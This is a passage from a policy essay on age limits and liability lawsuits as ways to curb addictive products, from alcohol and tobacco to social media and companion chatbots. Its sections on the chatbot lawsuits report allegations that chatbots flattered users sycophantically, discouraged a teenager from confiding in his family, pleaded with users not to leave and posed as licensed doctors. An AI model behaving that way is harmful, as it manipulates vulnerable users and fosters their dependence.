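Early use may also shape later use. In Becker and Murphy's model, a brief spell of heavier smoking can lead to a lasting addiction. A few months of experimenting at fifteen could be enough, and a law that delays the experimenting might prevent the addiction permanently. Nearly nine in ten Americans who smoke daily first tried a cigarette before 18, but that alone is weak evidence that starting early causes addiction, since the people most drawn to smoking probably also start earliest.

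Drinking ages provide a better test because American states set different ones in the 1970s and 1980s. Karen Norberg and colleagues found in 2009 that adults who had been able to buy alcohol legally before 21 had 31% higher odds of a recent drinking disorder, even in their forties and fifties. People's state and year of birth don't depend on how much they like alcohol, so early access probably explains at least part of the difference.

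For phones and chatbots, the argument still rests largely on analogy. Allcott and colleagues studied only adults, and their main results for participants under 30 were similar to those for the whole sample. They also think it is unclear whether teenagers are better off with no social media than with unregulated use.

### Drinking and smoking at 21

Americans a few weeks under 21 and a few weeks over it differ little except in whether they can legally buy alcohol, so any abrupt change at that birthday is probably due to the law. Carpenter and Dobkin (2009), in *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality*, found that at 21 the number of days on which people drink jumps by 21% and the death rate by 9%, or roughly 8 extra deaths a year per 100,000 people. Deaths in road accidents rise by 14%, suicides by 15%, and deaths from alcohol overdoses and other alcohol-related causes by 30%.

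The same figures show that many people evade the limit. Drinking days rise by only 21% at age 21, so people just under 21 already drink on about five days for every six days that people just over 21 drink. They use fake identity cards, or older friends buy for them. The limit still saves lives because even modest changes in drinking affect the number of deaths. Carpenter and Dobkin estimate that 1% more drinking days means 0.4% more deaths at this age.

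The jump may overstate what the law prevents, though. *Does the Minimum Drinking Age Reduce or Delay Traffic Mortality?* (2014) raises the possibility that people drink most heavily just after they gain access, then less as the novelty wears off. If so, a drinking age of 18 would bring the same burst of drinking three years earlier, and some of the deaths that the law seems to prevent at 20 are only delayed until 21.

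Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21 in December 2019, after many states and towns had done so. Benjamin Hansen, Joseph Sabia and colleagues compared states that changed their laws at different times and found that a statewide limit of 21 reduced smoking among people aged 18 to 20 by 2 to 4 percentage points. Smoking also fell among 16- and 17-year-olds, who were already too young to buy cigarettes. Many of them had been getting cigarettes from 18-year-old classmates, who could no longer buy them legally.

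These limits are enforceable because shop staff can ask for identification at every sale, and a shop that sells to children can be fined or lose its licence. Phone games have no shop counter where staff can check a player's age.

### Curfews for gamers

From November 2011, South Korea required companies to block under-16s from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. Changjun Lee and colleagues estimated in 2017 that the rule added about a minute and a half of sleep a night. Jiyun Choi and colleagues, using national surveys from 2011 to 2015, found that internet use fell slightly in the first year and then rose, and that the rule had no meaningful effect on sleep.

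Children could get around the curfew by logging in with a parent's registration number or switching to phone games, which it didn't cover and which took over much of the market during the decade. The curfew also had little play to prevent, since most children were asleep for most of those hours anyway. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a cap on a person's total time can make services less addictive, but this curfew still let companies compete for children's time during the other eighteen hours. South Korea abolished it at the end of 2021.

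China went much further. In November 2019 it limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays, and barred them from playing overnight. Since September 2021 it has allowed them to play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays.

In a 2023 paper, David Zendle and colleagues tested the 2019 rule using records of about 7 billion hours of play from 2.4 billion accounts. The data came from Unity, whose software many games run on. After the rule took effect, an account was 1.14 times as likely as before to show heavy play in a given week. The researchers had decided in advance that a change this small would not count as meaningful, and they found no credible evidence that heavy play had fallen.

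However, their data did not include players' ages, and the rule applies only to minors. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of the time spent on its Chinese games in September 2020. If the share was similar in Unity's records, halving children's play would have reduced the total by only about 3%, which would be hard to notice. The study is good evidence that the rule didn't reduce heavy play in general, but weak evidence about its effect on children.

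Tencent reported that minors' share had fallen to 0.7% by September 2021, just after the stricter rule began. That would be a very large drop, but the figure counts children who play on adults' accounts as adults. Tencent scans the faces of some players on adult accounts to catch this, but traders have rented out adult accounts to children. The figure is therefore evidence that companies enforced the rule on accounts they knew to be children's, which Belgium never managed with loot boxes, but it doesn't measure how much children still play.

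### Australia's ban on social media accounts

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from holding accounts. *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026) describes this as the first law of its kind to put that duty on the platforms. Children who keep an account face no penalty, and neither do their parents. The ban covers only accounts, so a child can still watch YouTube without logging in.

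The Star's *‘A minute to get around it’* (2026) reports that platforms had removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts by the middle of that month. Meta puts its own total for the first year at 1.5 million teenage accounts, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of the 4.7 million must have been second or abandoned accounts.

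Surveys of children give a better idea of what changed. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15, and a parent of each, just before the ban began and again about three months later (*Early days, early insights*, 2026).

| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with their own account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
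| Children who thought most people their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

On balance, about a fifth of the children with accounts had lost or given them up, but far fewer had stopped using the platforms. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing or in problematic online use, the survey's closest measure of dependence. Children spent more time on messaging and video games, and more of them used Pinterest, which the ban did not cover. Holt (2026) points out in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that their use of AI chatbots showed no statistically significant change. The ban didn't send large numbers of children to chatbots, at least in the first three months.

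The ban was easy to evade. Half of the children who still had accounts said the platform had not asked them to confirm their age. Others had listed their age as 16 or over, or said the platform had guessed it wrongly. Few needed a VPN (software that disguises a user's location) or a parent's help. eSafety concludes that the conditions for the policy to work don't yet exist. Because the ban was barely enforced, eSafety's survey can't show what an enforced ban would do.

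*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) followed 408 teenagers independently of the regulator. After three months, over 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms. The researchers compared teenagers just under and just over 16, much as Carpenter and Dobkin had done at 21, and found no detectable difference in use. However, they had chosen a sample size to detect a 45-percentage-point gap in daily use, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

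Their simpler figures are more encouraging. The share of 14- and 15-year-olds who used social media every day fell from 78% to 69%, while the share among those over 16 rose from 80% to 89%. If daily use among the younger group would otherwise have risen by as much as it did among the older group, the ban reduced it by 18 percentage points. That is a lot to assume with so few participants, and daily use didn't fall among 12- and 13-year-olds.

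Any early gains may not last. Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, found that about 25% of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying with the ban after four months, but only about 5% were two months later. The first survey covered 835 teenagers, according to the paper's first version, *Why Bans Fail* (2026). Teenagers said they would comply only if two-thirds of their peers did, and they considered those who complied less popular. Compliance was well below that level even at 25%, so each teenager had a reason to go back to social media. The same collective trap kept American students on TikTok. In August, data from a parental control app also showed rising use of TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat among under-16s, according to CNA's *Social media use on the rise among Australian under-16s despite ban* (2026).

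The government responded in June by announcing plans to double the maximum fine. eSafety is investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and the current maximum is A$49.5 million (about US$35 million), according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). Meta takes in that much revenue worldwide in less than two hours. Legal challenges to the ban were due to be heard in November, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026).

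### Character.AI shuts out under-18s

The company Character.AI set the most drastic age limit on a chatbot so far. In October 2025, with lawsuits pending over teenagers' deaths, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and gradually lowered that limit. Afterwards they could still use other features, such as interactive stories in which they choose what happens next. The company said it would identify minors with its own age model and outside verification services.

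Reducing teenagers' access gradually made sense if their habit was strong, since a habit fades with lighter use. But no independent study seems to have followed the teenagers who lost access to their characters, so it isn't clear how many stopped, lied about their age or moved to another app. Character.AI's total audience did not collapse, but the company had said that minors made up less than a tenth of its users, so the total could have held up even if most of them left.

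The decision may also have cost the company little, since it probably spent more on computing for most of its users than it earned from them. A company that profited from its teenage users would have found it much harder to give them up.

Meta said in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a new version with parental controls. Anthropic already required users of Claude to be at least 18.

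### How a company guesses a user's age

The easiest check is to ask for a date of birth, which any child can make up. A company can instead ask for an identity document, estimate age from a selfie, or infer it from how someone uses the product. Documents are the most accurate but reveal the most about the user. Selfies are least useful for users near the age limit, because a face seldom shows whether someone is 15 or 16.

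OpenAI began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The system estimates age from signals such as how long an account has existed and what times of day it is used. If the system can't tell whether someone is an adult, ChatGPT applies its under-18 settings, which restrict sexual and violent material and romantic roleplay. Adults who get those settings by mistake can prove their age to an outside verification company. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, which addresses dependence more directly than filtering content does.

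Even a fairly accurate age-detection system makes many mistakes on a large service. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, a tenth of them under 18, and its system recognises 90% of the minors but mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. It would restrict 9 million minors and 4.5 million adults, and miss a million minors. A third of those restricted would be adults, because adults far outnumber minors on the service. A company could make the system less strict to annoy fewer paying customers, but it would then miss more children.

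### Bills in Congress and plans elsewhere

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would put Character.AI's rule into federal law. As introduced, it would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors and require them to verify the age of every chatbot user. Its definition of a companion includes chatbots designed to simulate friendship or therapeutic communication, so the ban's reach would depend largely on whether a court thought a sympathetic general assistant was designed to do that.

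Other senators have proposed milder rules. John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June 2026, partly in response to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and bar chatbots from romantic interactions with children, as News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports.

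The House and Senate disagree about how much to require of companies. In June the House passed a package of child safety bills by 267 votes to 117, but left out the duty of care that senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). That duty would give companies a general responsibility to prevent foreseeable harm. A Senate committee has since advanced four rival proposals, which cover addictive design and chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

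State legislators have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills (Ambrose, 2026, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*). California's legislature went furthest in 2025, when it passed a bill that would have barred companion chatbots for minors if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he feared it would amount to a total ban for minors. He instead signed SB 243, a milder bill that requires break reminders.

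Governments abroad have mostly started with social media. Britain announced in June 2026 that it would stop platforms from serving under-16s, and France's National Assembly has passed an age limit of 15, as Barnes and colleagues report. The British government had said in February that it would bring all chatbots under the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content. In Australia, industry codes that took effect in March require companion apps to keep sexual material and content about self-harm away from minors. Neither the British chatbot plan nor the Australian codes set a minimum age for using AI companions.

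*Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), a medical journal editorial, describes the European Parliament's non-binding resolution of November 2025 as a call for social media bans. The resolution also proposed a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, with access from 13 if parents agree.

### Would a limit hold better on chatbots?

Because people mostly use chatbots alone, a teenager can give up a companion character without two-thirds of her class doing the same. An age limit on companion apps therefore avoids the problem that seems to have undermined compliance in Australia.

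On the other hand, a teenager can more easily replace a companion app in secret, because nobody at school needs to know which one she uses and there are many small companies to choose from. She could also turn to a general assistant, which a strict limit on companion apps alone would not cover. Extending the limit to every chatbot would also take away help with schoolwork such as algebra.

Evasion can also leave a child less protected than before. A fifteen-year-old who claims to be 19 gets the adult version of a chatbot, without the teenage filters or the hours her parents set. She also has a reason not to tell them when something goes wrong. The share of Australian parents who didn't know about their child's social media use rose from 23% to 33%, which may be an early sign of this secrecy, though some parents may just have assumed the ban was working.

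### What the checks cost everyone else

A company has to check adults' ages as well to keep out fifteen-year-olds. In October 2025 Discord, a chat platform, disclosed that hackers had obtained images of identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users from an outside supplier. Many of those users had sent the documents to prove their age. The risk is greater for a companion app, where a leak could connect a person's passport to their romantic conversations.

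Age checks can collect less personal data. A California law passed in 2025 and due to apply from 2027 requires a phone or computer's operating system to ask for the user's age once and give each app only an age range. A companion app would then learn that the user is under 18 without seeing a document. But the law accepts whatever age someone enters during setup, so it works best when a parent sets up the device.

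Children would also lose things that help them. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) summarises the objection that blocking access can infringe children's rights to information and free expression. Ambrose, whose think tank gets some of its funding from technology companies, argues that legislators are copying approaches that failed for social media. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) opposes another federal bill on civil-liberties grounds. These objections are strong against a ban on all chatbots, which would stop a shy fourteen-year-old from asking one about a rash. They are weaker against a rule that stops chatbots from begging children not to leave, because no child benefits from the begging.

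Parents can also act together without a law. Allcott and colleagues describe Wait Until 8th, an American pledge not to give children smartphones before the end of eighth grade. The pledge takes effect only when ten families in the same grade at the same school have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone. A similar pledge about companion apps would need fewer families, since children don't use these apps to reach each other.

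Age limits don't protect adults, who make up the great majority of chatbot users. Adults have self-control problems too, as Allcott and colleagues found in an experiment whose participants were 34 on average. Carpenter and Dobkin's results also show what can happen when protection ends on a birthday. A user who turns 18 gets the full version of a companion app overnight, from a company that has lost its teenage customers and so depends more on keeping its adult ones.

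## Can lawsuits make companies bear the cost?

Taxes, design rules and age limits require a government to decide in advance what to discourage. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, leaves more of that decision to the company. It can release a design without asking anyone, but it must pay compensation if a court later finds that the design wrongfully hurt someone. A company that expects this has a reason to examine its designs before release, and it knows far more about them than a legislator does. Some of OpenAI's staff warned that version HH of GPT-4o was too eager to validate people. Fear of a lawsuit gives managers a reason to listen to warnings like that, though it may also lead them to keep such warnings out of writing.

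### When the threat of a lawsuit works

American lawyers often explain negligence with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner was at fault for skipping a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss the accident would cause.

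Suppose a companion app sends notifications in which a character says it is lonely. The notifications bring in $2 million a year and do $50,000 of harm to each of 200 users, or $10 million in total. Dropping them would cost the company less than the harm they do, so keeping them is negligent. If every harmed user sued and won, the company would drop the notifications. If only one in ten did, it would pay $1 million in damages and keep them.

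A court could restore the incentive by multiplying each award by ten. Juries can already increase awards by adding punitive damages to punish especially bad conduct, but they don't set the amount by estimating how many victims never sued.

Multiplying damages doesn't help if the harm is spread so thinly that nobody sues. Allcott and colleagues estimate that excess social media use costs $20.3 billion a year. That comes to about $80 per user, and few people would hire a lawyer over that amount. A class action lets many people sue together, but the court would still have to work out who had been harmed, and it couldn't do that from usage records alone.

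Plaintiffs would also struggle to prove causation. Suppose the law treated wanting a chatbot more while liking it less as an injury. Based on Kirk and colleagues' figures, of every 25 people who showed this pattern with a warm chatbot, only about four would have done so because of the warmth. Courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so all 25 would lose, including the four whom the warmth had harmed.

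Liability can also make companies too cautious, because courts don't hear from the users a chatbot has helped, such as a widow it comforted at night. A company worried about lawsuits might make its chatbot answer any mention of sadness with a helpline number and end the conversation.

### K.G.M. v. Meta

In early 2026, a Los Angeles jury became the first to decide whether social media companies were liable for designing their apps to be addictive. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said she became addicted and that this worsened her mental health. Section 230, a 1996 law, shields platforms from liability for what other people post. Her lawyers therefore focused on design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) explains.

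On 25 March the jury found Meta and Google-owned YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, and found that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming the plaintiff (Ortutay 2026). Under that test, jurors could find for her even if they thought other things in her life had hurt her too. They also found that the companies had failed to warn of the dangers. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with her on every question, according to Good Morning America, and a civil verdict in California needs only nine.

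The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) puts the punitive damages at $2.1 million for Meta and $900,000 for YouTube. Meta's total of $4.2 million is about 11 minutes of its worldwide revenue. But this was a test case for thousands of similar lawsuits. If 2,000 other plaintiffs each won as much from Meta, it would owe them $8.4 billion.

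It is uncertain whether lawsuits will make companies bear the cost. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube said it would too. An appeals court could still rule that features such as an endless feed are inseparable from the posts that Section 230 covers.

The next test case in Los Angeles produced no verdict. Meta settled during jury selection (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*), which left Snap, the maker of Snapchat, as the only defendant. Snap settled too (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2 November 2026). Settlements like these compensate the plaintiffs, but other companies don't learn which designs a jury would condemn.

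States can avoid some of the obstacles that individuals face. The day before the K.G.M. verdict, a jury in New Mexico found for the state against Meta and set a $375 million penalty. New Mexico's consumer law allows up to $5,000 per violation, so the penalty equals the maximum for 75,000 violations. The state did not have to prove what each child had lost. But the case was also about sexual predators, so the penalty was not for addictive design alone. Meta said it would appeal.

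### The chatbot lawsuits

The best-known chatbot case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker, Character Technologies, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had formed a romantic attachment to one of the app's characters. Other families also sued, and in January 2026 the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's (CNN, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides*, 2026). The terms are not public.

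Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family. In their amended complaint, they say his use rose from a few dozen messages a day in January 2025 to about 300 a day in April, the month he died. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. In November 2025, plaintiffs in seven more lawsuits blamed GPT-4o for four suicides and three mental health crises, and accused OpenAI of releasing the model despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic.

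In most of these suits, the injury is a death or a breakdown, and plaintiffs cite dependence only as part of the explanation. This limits how well the suits can deter companies from cultivating dependence. A company can greatly reduce its legal risk by detecting talk of suicide and responding well, without making its chatbot any easier to stop using.

The lawsuits seem to have changed products. Character.AI added pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources and later barred minors from open-ended chat. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued. Legislators and the press were also pressuring both companies, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

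Kentucky and Pennsylvania have also sued Character.AI. Kentucky sued in January 2026 under consumer protection law, accusing the company of endangering children while marketing the app as harmless entertainment. Pennsylvania's lawsuit is about characters that presented themselves as licensed doctors. A state that sues over deceptive marketing, as New Mexico did, can rely on what the company told the public and doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular person's illness.

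### Is a chatbot's reply a product or speech?

A company that sells a defective ladder is liable for the injuries it causes, but American courts have been reluctant to hold publishers liable for harm caused by what they publish. In the 1980s, a California court dismissed a case brought by parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide. The First Amendment may also protect a chatbot's replies if courts treat them like songs, but the company may be liable for a dangerous design if the chatbot counts as a product.

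In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of a federal court in Florida let most of the claims in the Garcia case proceed. Character Technologies had argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The case settled, so no appeals court will review her ruling, which doesn't bind other judges.

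Judge Kuhl ruled differently on social media in 2023, rejecting the product liability claims but allowing those based on ordinary negligence, which is why the K.G.M. jury considered negligence. A plaintiff may therefore be able to win without a product liability claim, although a negligence claim still has to overcome a First Amendment defense.

The distinction is easier to apply to some features than others. A daily reward or a midnight notification is plainly a design choice. A character's plea for the user not to leave is harder to classify because it consists of words, but the company chose the training and instructions that make such words likely. Section 230 probably gives a chatbot company less protection than it gives Meta, because the company's own model generates the replies. Since January 2026, defendants in California also may not escape liability by arguing that an AI system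 caused the harm autonomously.

If juries react like the participants in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, lawsuits will discourage begging more than they discourage the hint about "one more thing", which kept people longest.

### What happened with tobacco

Smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954. Over the next forty years they filed more than 800 claims and won only two at trial, and both verdicts were reversed on appeal. The companies argued that no one could prove what had caused a particular cancer, and that smokers had chosen to smoke. They also spent so heavily on their defence that many plaintiffs ran out of money.

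The breakthrough against tobacco companies came in 1994, when Mississippi sued to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers. Other states followed. Unlike individual smokers who sued, a state could not be blamed for choosing to smoke, and it could use statistics about thousands of patients instead of proving that smoking had made a particular patient sick. Leaked company documents showed that executives had privately called nicotine addictive decades earlier.

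In November 1998 the four largest tobacco companies settled with 46 states (the other four had settled separately). They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, to give up billboards, cartoon characters and branded merchandise, and to make millions of internal documents public. They also funded a foundation that ran anti-smoking advertisements aimed at teenagers.

The companies immediately raised prices by 45 cents a pack, or about a fifth. Because their annual payments depend on how many cigarettes they sell, the settlement works much like a tax, and smokers pay most of it. The states also passed laws that made companies outside the settlement set aside a similar sum per cigarette, so they couldn't undercut the companies that had joined. Competition therefore did little to undo the price rise at first.

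The share of American high school students who smoked fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003. Several states raised cigarette taxes in those years, so the settlement was only one cause. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues attributed about 22% of the fall between 1999 and 2002 to the foundation's advertisements. Despite the marketing rules, the industry's spending on advertising and promotion more than doubled between 1998 and 2003, to about $15 billion. Most of that went on discounts that offset part of the price rise.

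A settlement with chatbot companies could fairly easily copy the tobacco deal's document disclosure and marketing rules. The deal's effect on prices would be harder to reproduce, since most chatbot users pay nothing. Charging companies for each hour that minors use their chatbots might come closest, though the companies would bear that cost instead of the users.

Lawsuits against social media companies have progressed much faster than smokers' lawsuits did, partly because many of the plaintiffs were children when they started using the platforms, and juries are less inclined to say that a nine-year-old made her own choice. An adult who can't stop talking to a companion character would probably face the same argument that defeated smokers for forty years, that using the product was their own choice.

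### When the company can't pay

Liability deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. Suppose a design would earn $3 million but has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, so a company that could pay in full would drop the design. A company worth $30 million can lose at most $30 million, so its expected loss is only $300,000, and it would go ahead.

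Character.AI filed for bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The two winning bids include about $45 million in cash, which would cover seven awards to claimants the size of K.G.M.'s if no other creditor took a share.

The company is asking to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). A buyer on those terms generally takes the app without the old lawsuits, and people with claims against the company have to seek a share of the proceeds. Creditors benefit because buyers pay more for assets without lawsuits attached, but the product that allegedly caused the harm can keep operating under an owner who isn't liable for it.

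Bankruptcy also automatically halts private lawsuits against a company. States can usually keep enforcing their consumer laws, but they can't collect money ahead of other creditors. They can still bargain over the sale. In October a coalition of attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with child safety, age checks and privacy (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Harrison Dupré reports that 42 of them moved to block the sale in November. They say the company's data includes 2.1 million American accounts belonging to minors.

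In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders, but much of that money went to shareholders and so left the company. Garcia also sued Google, and Judge Conway let those claims proceed partly because Google had allegedly supplied essential components. Google joined the settlements. Plaintiffs can sometimes sue a wealthy supplier or partner when a company can't pay, but most small companion apps don't have a backer like Google.

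A government could require companion apps to carry liability insurance, as drivers must. An insurer that expected to pay for harm would charge more for an app that pleads with users not to leave, so even a company with no assets would pay for its design each year. But insurers have few verdicts from which to estimate the risk. They would also charge nothing for harm that never reaches a court, such as a user losing forty minutes of sleep every night.
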